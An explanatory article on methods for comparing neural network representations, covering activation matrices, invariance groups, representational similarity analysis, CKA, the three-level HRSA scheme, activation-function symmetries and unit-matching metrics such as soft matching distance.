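# Comparing neural representations at three levels: coordinates, geometry and function

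## What is compared when two neural networks are compared

Comparing neural representations means measuring how similarly two neural networks respond to the same inputs. A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit, also called a neuron or hidden dimension. Two training runs that start from different random weights often reach similar accuracy with very different activations, so a researcher cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the two networks arrived at the same solution.

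Researchers compare neural networks for many purposes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists studies of how networks change during training, how extra width or depth affects them, and how well a small network has learned what a larger one learned. The survey describes more than thirty similarity measures for activations alone. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they test a computer model of vision against brain recordings, and some of the most widely used methods come from neuroscience.

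### The activation matrix

A comparison begins with a fixed set of N inputs, such as photographs or sentences. The researcher runs each input through a network and records the activations of the D units in one layer. These activations form a table X with N rows and D columns, called the activation matrix. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's response to all the inputs.

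For some networks, the researcher must also decide what counts as a row. A layer of an image network may produce a grid of numbers for each picture, which the researcher flattens into one long row. A language model has separate activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each token position its own row.

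The activation matrix can also be seen as a cloud of N points in a D-dimensional space, where each unit is an axis and each row gives the coordinates of one point. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain area the same way, with one dimension for each neuron and one point for each pattern of activity.

Running the same inputs through a second network, in the same order, produces a second matrix Y. Each row of Y corresponds to the same row of X because both are responses to the same input. The columns do not correspond in this way, so subtracting Y from X does not measure the difference between the networks.

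The activation matrices of two layers cannot be subtracted if the layers have different widths, such as 768 and 4,096 units. Even when the widths are equal, subtraction does not help much, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two units of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of its activation matrix without changing what the network computes. The axes may be arbitrary too. One network may have a unit that responds to fur and a unit that responds to wheels, while a second network spreads both features over many units. Reordering the columns would not then make the matrices match, but the next layer in either network could recover both features, because it takes weighted sums of all the units.

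An invented example with three photographs and two units per network makes this concrete.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Second cat | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Truck | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 4) |

A and B differ in every entry, but B is A rotated by a quarter turn, so the distances between pictures are the same in both. The two cats are 1 apart, and the second cat is 2 from the truck. Network C is A with the second unit multiplied by four, which changes some of the distances. The second cat is now 4 from the first cat but still 2 from the truck, so its nearest neighbour is no longer the first cat.

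### From responses to relations between responses

The usual way around the missing correspondence predates modern neural networks. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked how a mental representation could resemble the thing it represents. They proposed comparing the relations among objects with the relations among their representations. The representation of a square should be more similar to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light, but it need not itself be square. Shepard and Chipman called this correspondence between relations second-order isomorphism.

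Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) turned this idea into a general method for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis*. Comparing a computational model with brain activity ordinarily requires specifying which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or voxel (the small block of tissue that a brain scan measures as one unit). The same difficulty arises when comparing two people, two species, or scanner data with electrode data. They suggested computing a representational dissimilarity matrix for each system, a table of how dissimilar its responses to each pair of stimuli are, and comparing these tables instead of the activity patterns.

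Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe representational similarity analysis in three steps. The researcher first estimates the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes in each system. The second step is to compute the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns within a system, often as one minus their correlation across units, which gives one table per system. The researcher then correlates the entries of the two tables, often by rank. With 100 stimuli, each table holds 4,950 distinct pairs, regardless of the number of units or voxels. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) adds a step of statistical inference, because researchers normally want the result to hold for other stimuli and other subjects. The paper also reports that better distance measures have replaced the correlation distance as the standard for brain data. Noise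 makes any two measured patterns look further apart than they are, and cross-validated distances remove that bias.

The procedure can also be used without brain data. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) applies it to the word vectors of language models at successive stages of training, and cites as one of the procedure's merits that it can compare systems with different numbers of features. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) uses it to compare algorithms for reinforcement learning (learning from reward), with task states as the stimuli.

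### The Gram matrix

Much of the work on artificial networks uses a particular table of relations, the Gram matrix. Its entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their two rows: multiply the activations unit by unit and add up the results. In matrix form this is

G = XXᵀ.

G is an N × N matrix whatever the width of the layer. For network A above, the inner product is 2·2 + 0·1 = 4 for the two cats, 0 for the first cat and the truck, and 1 for the second cat and the truck. Network B gives the same three numbers.

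The Gram matrix also contains all the distances, since

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ.

For the second cat and the truck in network A, this comes to 5 + 1 − 2 = 4, so the distance between them is 2. The Gram matrix does not record the choice of axes. If two activation matrices of equal width have the same Gram matrix, some rotation or reflection maps one exactly onto the other. Moving from X to G therefore loses the identity of the units but keeps the arrangement of the points.

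### Transformations and invariance

Whether that loss matters depends on what the comparison is for, and the concept that makes the choice precise is invariance. A metric, in the loose sense of any score of similarity or distance between two representations, is invariant to a transformation if applying it to a representation leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues state this for whole groups of transformations. A metric m is invariant to a group if

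m(X, Y) = m(φ(X), ψ(Y))

for every X and Y and for any φ and ψ in the group. The two networks may thus undergo different transformations, one a turn of 30 degrees and the other a turn of 200, and the score must stay the same. It follows that such a metric cannot distinguish any two activation matrices that a member of the group connects.

The survey lists six groups that recur in the literature. In the table, angles are those between two rows as seen from the origin.

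| Transformation | Applied to X | Picture | Distances | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | add the same vector b to every row | the cloud slides without turning | kept | change |
| Permutation | XP, with P a reordering of columns | the axes trade names | kept | kept |
| Orthogonal | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | the cloud turns rigidly or flips into its mirror image | kept | kept |
| Isotropic scaling | aX, with a > 0 | the cloud swells or shrinks evenly | all multiply by a | kept |
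| Invertible linear | XA, with A invertible | the cloud stretches and shears, and a circle becomes an ellipse | change in general | change in general |
| Affine | XA, then add b to every row | stretching, shearing and sliding together | change in general | change in general |

Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation and every isotropic scaling is an invertible linear transformation. Affine transformations include all the other groups on the list. A metric that is invariant to one group is also invariant to any group contained in it. Klabunde and colleagues note that the list is not exhaustive.

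Translating the whole cloud of points changes the inner products, and hence the Gram matrix, even though the points stay in the same positions relative to one another. Researchers who want to ignore such shifts first subtract each column's mean from that column. This is called centring, and it puts the mean of the cloud at the origin.

### Linear readout, and a dispute about stretching

Most researchers accept that a comparison should ignore the order of the units. They disagree about whether it should also ignore invertible linear transformations, and this disagreement centers on the idea of a linear readout.

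A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activations in a layer, plus a constant. Chan and colleagues write this as XW + b, where X is the activations and the weights W and constant b are fitted to known labels. In network A, the first unit alone is enough to tell cats from trucks, since its activations for the three photographs are 2, 2 and 0. Restricting the readout to weighted sums tests whether information is explicit, meaning that a simple readout can extract it. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that processing can lose information about a stimulus but never add any, so the retina already contains everything about an image that later visual areas contain. Later areas change the form of that information. An object's category is implicit in the retina and becomes explicit in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

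Suppose that an invertible matrix A transforms a layer's activations from X to XA. A readout with weights W can then produce the same output by using A⁻¹W instead, because (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. The next layer of a network also begins with weighted sums, so its weights can be adjusted in the same way, leaving the network's output unchanged. According to the survey, Raghu and colleagues concluded from this argument that a similarity metric should be invariant to all invertible linear transformations. On their view, networks A and C in the example are equivalent.

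Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections to invariance to all invertible linear transformations. First, if a layer has more units than there are inputs, such a transformation exists between any two activation matrices of full rank (those in which no row is a linear combination of the others). With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 units, a trained network and a table of random numbers would ordinarily count as perfectly similar. Second, gradient descent adjusts weights faster along directions in which the activations vary more, so stretching a representation changes the course of training even though it preserves the information. For this reason, they preferred invariance to orthogonal transformations.

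The first objection no longer holds once there are far more inputs than units, but the second does not depend on the sample. Even so, Raghu and colleagues' point still holds for anyone who asks only what a finished network could pass on to a suitably adjusted next layer, so the two camps are answering different questions about the same activations.

### The cloud as a surface

The cloud of points in a layer with 4,096 units could spread in 4,096 independent directions, but real inputs rarely vary in so many ways. When a camera films a cup on a turntable, for example, only the cup's angle changes from frame to frame. If the activations change smoothly with the angle, they trace a closed loop through the 4,096-dimensional space. Varying the lighting as well would widen the loop into a surface. Such a curve or surface, or its counterpart in a few more dimensions, is called a manifold.

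The manifold hypothesis, as Klabunde and colleagues state it, is that high-dimensional representations are expected to concentrate near a low-dimensional manifold. This is an assumption about data, and how well it holds may vary across layers and sets of inputs. If it holds, the rows of an activation matrix are a sample of points from the manifold. Two points on opposite sides of a fold can then be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, a difference that a metric may or may not capture. The choice of inputs also matters, because a few hundred photographs of cats reveal little about how a network arranges trucks.

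### Which differences should count

In the small example, whether two networks count as similar depends on what is compared. A and B differ in every entry but have the same geometry. A and C have identical first columns and allow the same linear readouts, but the second cat's nearest neighbour in C is different from its nearest neighbour in A. Comparisons of real systems can disagree in similar ways. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-scanning study by Brouwer and Heeger, who could decode colours most accurately from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. However, the arrangement of colours in V1 did not match how similar people perceive colours to be, while the arrangement in the later area V4 did. Comparing the areas only by decoding accuracy would have missed the match in V4.

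No single invariance is right for every case. Ignoring rotations is sensible for hidden units whose axes have no particular meaning, but it would be a mistake for word vectors built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". At a network's output, the order of the columns also matters because each column stands for a class. A metric that ignored permutations there would treat a network that is certain of "cat" and one that is certain of "truck" as the same. Klabunde and colleagues say a metric should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the representations count as equivalent. A metric with too little invariance counts irrelevant differences, while one with too much misses real ones. Chan and colleagues sort the possibilities into three levels, according to whether one compares coordinates, geometry or function. At every level, interpreting a similarity score requires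 deciding which differences between the two networks should count.

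## Three levels of comparison and the invariances each requires

Chan and colleagues published their three-level scheme, Hierarchical Representation Similarity Analysis (HRSA), in January 2026, in a study of why extra training in reasoning did not turn language models into better text-embedding models (models that convert a text into a single vector). The scheme applies to any two activation matrices with matching rows. Each level addresses a different question and specifies which transformations must leave a metric unchanged and which must change it.

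### The rules

Comparisons at the raw level, which Chan and colleagues call the representation level, test whether two networks have the same features on the same axes. The axes count as meaningful, so rotating one of the activation matrices must change the score.

A comparison at the geometry level tests whether the two clouds of points have the same shape. The metric must be invariant to any combination of rotations, reflections and isotropic scaling. Its value must change when a transformation shears a cloud or stretches it more in some directions than in others.

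The function level concerns what a readout can do with the activations. Here a metric must be invariant to any transformation that preserves the decision boundary, the line or surface in activation space where the predicted class changes.

Chan and colleagues suggest default metrics for each level and list alternatives.

| Level | Rule | Default metrics | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | react to orthogonal transformations | correlation of same-numbered units; structure of the Procrustes map | optimal transport; manifold alignment loss |
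| Geometry | ignore orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling; react to uneven stretching and shearing | linear CKA; k-NN overlap | CKA with an RBF kernel; geodesic distances |
| Function | ignore whatever preserves the decision boundary | transferred linear probe; zero-shot accuracy | mutual information; exact agreement of behaviour |

The raw-level correlation pairs units by index and averages the correlations across pairs. Procrustes analysis finds the orthogonal transformation that best maps one activation matrix onto the other. Optimal transport measures how far one set of units must be moved to match the other, without rotation. A manifold alignment loss penalises mismatched features directly.

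Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how closely two centred Gram matrices agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. An RBF kernel replaces the inner products in those matrices with a similarity that decreases with distance. The k-NN overlap is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Geodesic distances are measured along the manifold instead of in a straight line through the space.

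A transferred linear probe is a linear readout trained on one network and applied unchanged to the other. Zero-shot accuracy is a network's accuracy on a task it wasn't trained for. Mutual information measures how much knowing one representation reduces uncertainty about the other.

According to Chan and colleagues, invariances rather than metrics define the levels. Researchers may use any metric that has the invariances a level requires, so the scheme could still hold if, for example, someone found a flaw in CKA.

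The three invented networks from the previous section show how much the results of comparisons at the three levels can differ. Network B is network A with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, and network C is network A with its second unit's activation multiplied by four. The probe in the table fits A and labels a picture a cat if the first unit's activation exceeds 1.

| Comparison | A with B | A with C |
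|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of same-numbered units | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.64 |
| Probe from A, applied unchanged | 1 of 3 pictures correct | 3 of 3 correct |
| Probe refitted to each network | 3 of 3 correct | 3 of 3 correct |

The correlation between A and B is 0.5 for the first units and −0.5 for the second, so the average is 0. Their CKA score is perfect because their Gram matrices are identical. For A and C, the correlation score is higher than the CKA score, because multiplying a unit by four leaves its correlations unchanged but changes the shape of the cloud.

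### Why geometry ignores rotation but not stretching

The geometry rule matches the one that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) defended in the dispute about stretching. The paper's objection about layers with more units than inputs rests on a theorem. Let X and Y be activation matrices of rank N, with N rows (inputs) and D columns (units), where D is at least N. If a similarity score s is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of its first argument, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

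The proof constructs a transformation that turns X into Y:

1. The N rows of X are linearly independent. Add D − N further rows that span the remaining directions of the space. The result is a square, invertible matrix X′. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first N rows of that equation are XA = Y. Hence s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

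Setting Z equal to X gives s(Y, X) = s(X, X). Two unrelated networks therefore get the same score as a network compared with itself.

The three-photograph example illustrates the theorem. The photographs form a triangle in a plane, and stretching, shearing and sliding can turn any triangle into any other. Under a metric that ignores all these operations, any two such networks are identical, unless the three points of one fall on a line. The problem arises here with only two units for three inputs because centring removes one degree of freedom. For centred data in general, it begins at N − 1 units.

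More inputs would solve the problem, but there may not be enough available. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small filters across a picture) have layers with more units than there are training examples. They find it unnatural that a metric could require more data than training the network did.

A simple case shows how their objection about gradient descent works. Suppose that gradient descent fits a linear readout to a layer's activations by minimising squared error. Along each principal direction of the cloud, every step multiplies the remaining error in the weights by

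1 − ηλ,

where η is the step size and λ is the variance of the activations in that direction. If ηλ is 0.5 in one direction and 0.005 in another, ten steps leave about 0.1% of the error in the high-variance direction and 95% in the low-variance direction.

Rotating the cloud turns these directions but keeps every λ, so training follows a rotated version of the same path. Multiplying the low-variance direction by ten makes its λ a hundred times larger, and the readout then learns both directions equally fast. If training stops early, the readout will therefore depend on the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues extend this to whole networks. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training paths unchanged, but an arbitrary linear transformation can change it.

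Kornblith and colleagues add evidence from trained networks. Two networks that started from different random weights developed similar leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these components, so they too are similar across networks. Techniques such as style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, rely on these distances. A metric that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks match only in their leading components or only in components that barely vary.

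One might look for a compromise in which a metric ignores rotations and also lets each unit have its own scale. No such compromise exists. Any invertible matrix can be written as

A = UΣVᵀ,

a rotation or reflection, then a separate rescaling of each axis, then another rotation or reflection. A metric that ignores all of these steps ignores every invertible linear transformation. For this reason, the geometry rule allows only isotropic scaling.

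A researcher can still make the transition gradual by changing the activations before comparing them. Whitening rescales a cloud of activations until its variance is equal in every direction, which removes the differences that stretching creates. Klabunde and colleagues describe a metric by Williams and colleagues in which a setting, α, controls the amount of whitening. At α = 1 there is no whitening, and the metric is invariant to rotation, translation and isotropic scaling. At α = 0 whitening is complete, and the metric is invariant to all affine transformations. Intermediate values reduce the effect of stretching without removing it, which HRSA's yes-or-no rules do not cover.

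### The cost of a wrong invariance

Kornblith and colleagues tested metrics by using them to match layers. They trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position.

In small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, while linear HSIC, the same score without normalisation, did so only 22.2% of the time. The two formulas differ only in that CKA is invariant to isotropic scaling. Without that invariance, a layer can score highly against many others simply because its activations are large, so the metric counts an arbitrary difference in scale as a difference in representation.

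The same test on Transformers shows the opposite error. The networks translated English into German, and their encoders alternated between attention sublayers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward sublayers, which process each word separately. Before each sublayer, the network multiplied every channel by its own learned factor. After this rescaling, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern, in which each sublayer resembled others of the same type.

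Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) could not show this pattern. CCA finds weighted sums of one network's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's, so its scores do not change under any invertible linear transformation, including this rescaling. The accuracy of linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6% at this step, while the accuracy of CCA, summarised by its mean squared correlation, stayed at 87.8%.

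The Transformer results do not show that CKA is better overall. At the other three points where Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations, this version of CCA matched layers more accurately than linear CKA, by 95.2% to 73.6% in one case. They used 75,804 tokens, far more than the units in such a layer, so the collapse described in their theorem did not apply. Ignoring stretching hid a real pattern here, but CCA still matched most layers correctly.

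### How well the metrics fit the levels

Swapping metrics within a level is complicated because HRSA's rules don't specify how to handle some transformations, and its default metrics handle them differently.

Chan and colleagues say that raw-level metrics should be sensitive to permutations of the units as well as to rotations. The correlation of same-numbered units is sensitive to permutations, but their summary of the Procrustes map is not, because it measures how far each row of the map concentrates on a single unit. A map that only reorders the units therefore gets the highest possible score. Klabunde and colleagues also describe an optimal-transport metric, the soft matching distance, that is unaffected by the order of the units but sensitive to rotation.

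At the raw level, one can therefore ask whether unit 17 in one network matches unit 17 in the other, or whether it matches any single unit in the other. The first question makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy, because the copy inherits the numbering. For networks trained from different random initial weights, the numbering is arbitrary, so only a search over all units is informative.

Procrustes analysis could also belong to either the raw level or the geometry level, depending on whether the researcher examines the best map or the distance that remains after applying it. The best map O depends on the axes, because it becomes QᵀOR when X becomes XQ and Y becomes YR, with Q and R orthogonal. Chan and colleagues place the method at the raw level because they examine only the map. The remaining distance does not depend on the axes, but it does change with isotropic scaling, so it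 has the invariances the geometry level requires only if the researcher first scales both matrices to a common size.

The rule for the geometry level does not cover translation. Linear CKA ignores translation because it centres the activations. The HRSA version of k-NN overlap does not, because it compares angles measured from the origin, and moving all the points together can change which ones are neighbours. Invariance to isotropic scaling can also depend on how a measure is set up. Kornblith and colleagues note that CKA with an RBF kernel ignores isotropic scaling only if the kernel's width, which determines what counts as a small distance, scales with the distances between points, for instance as a fixed fraction of the median distance.

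Requiring a metric to be non-invariant to a group of transformations is also weaker than requiring it to be invariant. An invariant metric's score stays the same under every transformation in the group, whereas a non-invariant metric's score need only change under one. Linear CKA is non-invariant to stretching individual directions, but the size of the change depends on the direction. It gives most weight to directions with high variance, so stretching a direction in which the activations hardly vary may leave the score almost unchanged.

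The function level has a larger ambiguity. Suppose that Y = XA, and that a researcher trains probe weights w on X and applies them to Y. The predictions are XAw instead of Xw, and they agree for every possible X only if

Aw = w.

The probe that reads the first unit of network A has w = (1, 0). Multiplying the second unit by four satisfies the condition, and the probe works on network C. The quarter turn does not satisfy it, and the probe fails on network B. Chan and colleagues prove that transferred probes are sensitive to linear remixing. They treat this sensitivity as a requirement of the level because they want to know whether two models share readout directions.

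That requirement fits the rule about decision boundaries only if the readout stays fixed. If the readout may adapt, every invertible linear transformation preserves the possible decisions, and networks A, B and C are functionally equivalent. Chan and colleagues do not separate these two readings in their list of metrics. Transferring a probe requires a fixed readout, whereas every invertible transformation, linear or not, preserves mutual information.

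Kornblith and colleagues consider mutual information useless for comparing representations. In an invertible network, where each layer's input can be recovered from its output, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the network's input. The first and last layers would therefore be as similar by this measure as any other pair, even if a linear readout could recover the answer only from the last.

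### Other ways of drawing the levels

Neuroscientists had already treated geometry as an intermediate level. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend starting with a more abstract description of each brain area because no model can predict every neuron's response and the resulting behaviour. If one could, they argue, the idea of representational geometry might be unnecessary. The more abstract description can also reveal things that are hard to see in single cells. In one study they cite, Hegdé and Van Essen found that responses to symbols and patterns clustered by complexity in the visual areas V2 and V4 but not in V1. Patterns across many neurons separated the areas more clearly than the selectivity of single cells did.

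Geometry also captures more detail than a test of what a classifier can decode. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe two arrangements, one in which the members of each category are indistinguishable from one another and one in which the categories form separate clusters but every member remains distinct. A classifier can separate the categories in both, but later areas can identify individual objects only in the second. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) describe the wider problem of finding which aspects of brain activity matter to computation as peeling an onion.

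The neuroscientists' idea of geometry resembles HRSA's, but their most familiar distance measure fails HRSA's rotation test. Correlation distance is one minus the correlation of two patterns across units. Calculating it involves subtracting each pattern's average activation, which depends on the choice of axes. In network A, the first cat (2, 0) and the truck (0, 1) have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 2. In network B, the same pictures have the patterns (0, 2) and (−1, 0), with a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. A literal reading of HRSA would therefore place representational similarity analysis at the raw level when it uses correlation distance, although it would pass the rotation test with Euclidean distances.

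In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) add topology as a further step of abstraction. They use the term to mean which inputs are neighbours, regardless of exact distances. They suggest that two people, or two networks trained from different random weights, may arrange distant inputs differently while keeping the same neighbours. Their method treats all distances below a lower threshold as zero and all distances above an upper threshold as equally large. By adjusting the thresholds, a researcher can move continuously from full geometry to a list of neighbours. HRSA puts k-NN overlap, which compares neighbourhoods, on the same level as CKA, which compares global shape, whereas Lin and Kriegeskorte's scheme would treat k-NN overlap as more abstract.

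The extra step to topology can discard too much. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of striped patterns at every orientation, which should form a closed loop in many possible neural codes. If a brain area represents horizontal and vertical stripes more precisely than diagonal ones, the loop is uneven but has the same topology. In their tests on brain scans and convolutional networks, topological descriptions were at best about as good as ordinary representational similarity analysis at identifying brain regions and network layers.

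Klabunde and colleagues use only two categories, representational measures for activations and functional measures for outputs. They list invariances separately for each representational measure, so unit matching and CKA belong to the same category but have different invariances. Their functional measures generally need no invariances, since output columns have fixed meanings. Their survey lists GULP, a method based on linear probing, as a representational measure because it takes activations as input, whereas HRSA classifies probes as functional because they test what the activations can be used for.

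## The raw level: matching individual units and axes

Comparing two networks unit by unit makes sense only if their units are not an arbitrary choice of axes. The argument for ignoring invertible linear transformations depends on the next layer starting with weighted sums, which can undo any such transformation. But many layers first apply an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function, to each unit's value separately, which limits what the next layer can undo.

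### What an activation function leaves free

The activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose two inputs produce the values (1, −1) and (1, −3) just before ReLU. ReLU turns both into (1, 0). Rotating the original values by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0) and (2.83, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). The rotated layer separates two inputs that the original layer merged, so no change to the next layer's weights can make the two networks equivalent.

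Swapping the two units causes no such problem. Neither does doubling one of them, because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x) and the next layer can halve the corresponding weight.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations each activation function permits. An invertible matrix A, applied before the activation function σ, is permitted if some invertible matrix B satisfies

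σ(Ax) = Bσ(x)

for every x. Multiplying the layer's weights and biases by A and the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ then changes the hidden activations but leaves the network's output the same for every input. A change of weights with this property is a parameter symmetry.

| Activation function | Permitted transformations |
|---|---|
| None (identity) | any invertible linear transformation |
| Sigmoid | permutations |
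| ReLU and leaky ReLU | permutations combined with positive rescaling of each unit |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to exp(−x²/2) | permutations combined with sign flips |

The same pattern holds for many other activation functions. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates a theorem that, under mild conditions on a nonlinear activation function, every permitted transformation is a permutation of units combined with a rescaling of each one. *Relative Representations* (2024) lists GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, among the functions with this property.

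Godfrey and colleagues tested this in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They applied either a random permutation with positive rescaling or a random rotation just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The networks lost much less accuracy after the permutation and rescaling than after the rotation.

For a ReLU layer, a raw-level metric should ignore the order and positive scale of the units but detect rotations. Training can break these symmetries. For example, weight decay penalises large weights, so rescaling a unit can change the penalty.

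### Why a residual stream can rotate

A transformer passes information from layer to layer through a residual stream, which holds one vector for each token. Each sublayer reads from the stream through one weight matrix and adds its output back through another. It applies any nonlinearity between the two, so no elementwise activation function acts on the stream itself.

Let h be the stream as a row vector, W a matrix that reads from it and V a matrix that writes to it. For an orthogonal matrix Q, replace

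h with hQ, W with QᵀW, and V with VQ.

The reading step gives the same result as before, since (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. If we change every sublayer and the initial word vectors to match, the whole stream rotates and the output stays the same. The rotation must be the same throughout the stream because each layer adds its output to those of earlier layers.

Normalisation limits this freedom only slightly. Many language models divide the stream by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change. They then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which one can fold into the next weights before rotating. An older form of normalisation also subtracts the mean over coordinates, and a rotation commutes with that step only if it preserves the line through (1, 1, …, 1).

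Same-numbered units of a model and its fine-tuned version can be compared even in a residual stream, where the axes may be arbitrary, because the fine-tuned model starts with the original's axes. A low correlation between these units shows that fine-tuning has moved the features relative to the axes, but the network may still compute the same function.

Comparing individual units across independently trained networks with elementwise nonlinearities makes sense after a search for matching units. Comparing individual axes across independently trained residual streams has no agreed meaning, because a low score may reflect either different features or the same features in a rotated stream.

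### Evidence that some axes are privileged

The symmetries show which axes could matter, but not whether separate training runs produce similar axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) contrasts two hypotheses about this. The "convergent basis" hypothesis is that networks trained from different initial weights develop units with similar responses. The "arbitrary basis" hypothesis is that they develop similar representations in unrelated coordinate systems.

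To test whether a network's original axes have special status, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random basis. At each step they matched its units with those of a second network and measured the average correlation. The correlation fell steadily in both early and late layers of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, whereas rotation should make no systematic difference if the original axes have no special status. The same happened when the two networks had different architectures or different training data (CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100). The networks' axes were more alike than expected by chance, though far from identical.

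A rotation can also erase visible structure. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, contains many filters that detect edges at particular orientations. Khosla and Williams found few signs of edge detectors after they applied a random rotation that mixed the layer's 64 filters. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance treat the original and rotated versions as equivalent.

Godfrey and colleagues tied the special status of axes more directly to ReLU. They used network dissection, which checks whether a unit's responses coincide with a labelled concept such as an object or texture. Rotating the activations of a standard ResNet-50, an image network with residual connections, reduced the number of units that matched a concept. Rotation caused no such drop in a version they trained without the ReLU at the end of each residual block. In ConvNeXt, a newer network that also lacks an activation function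 at that point, rotation increased the number.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that such axes arise because they improve performance when nonlinearities break rotational symmetry. Another possible explanation is that units respond to faces, places or food because these categories matter biologically to humans, but the paper points out that artificial networks also have class-selective units, even though they have no information about that importance. To test its hypothesis, the paper proposes training networks to classify images while pushing their axes towards or away from those of a reference network.

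In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) address the question for brains, where many common methods also ignore the tuning of single neurons. According to Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, this work indicates that single neurons or voxels have similar response profiles across networks and across members of the same species.

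Agreement between axes explains only part of the similarity between networks. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. At the join, they allowed only permutation and positive rescaling of the channels (units repeated at every position in an image). Accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one of the layers they tested. When they allowed any affine transformation, it hardly fell at all, which means that many features were available in both networks but not on single matching channels.

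### Correlating and matching units

The strictest metric, dimension-wise correlation, compares units with the same number. If xⱼ and yⱼ are column j of the two activation matrices after centring, their correlation is

ρⱼ = xⱼᵀyⱼ / (‖xⱼ‖ ‖yⱼ‖),

and the score is the average over all j. Rescaling a unit by a positive number has no effect, which suits ReLU layers. Renumbering the units can reduce a perfect score to nearly zero.

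One-to-one matching removes the dependence on numbering. For two layers of equal width, the distance is

d(X, Y) = min over P of ‖X − YP‖,

where P ranges over permutation matrices and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Trying every permutation is hopeless, since even 20 units have more than 10¹⁸ orderings. Khosla and Williams explain the efficient solution as a transport problem. Each unit in one network is a warehouse with one load of material, each unit in the other network needs one load, and the cost of shipping from i to j is the squared distance ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² between their responses. Warehouses may split their loads, but an optimal plan never needs to, so a standard linear program finds the best pairing.

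The same picture suggests how to handle layers of different widths. In soft matching, each of the Dₓ units in the first layer ships 1/Dₓ of the material and each of the D_y units in the second receives 1/D_y. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount shipped from i to j, the soft matching distance is

d(X, Y) = √( min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ).

With equal widths, this distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √D. For centred columns of unit length, the same plan also maximises the similarity score Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ, which is the average correlation between matched units when the widths are equal.

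A simpler approach would pair each unit with its most similar counterpart and allow several units to share one. Khosla and Williams show how this "semi-matching" can mislead. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, with none in common, and network Z has six units, a copy of each unit in X and Y. Semi-matching gives a perfect score from X to Z and from Y to Z, so a wide layer can look similar to networks that have nothing in common with each other. Soft matching scores X and Y at 0.5 each against Z, because each lacks counterparts for half of Z's units.

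Any search for partners finds some by chance. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 unrelated, normally distributed candidates, a unit's best partner has a correlation of about 0.1. Khosla and Williams compared the score with its value after a random rotation, which is a useful safeguard.

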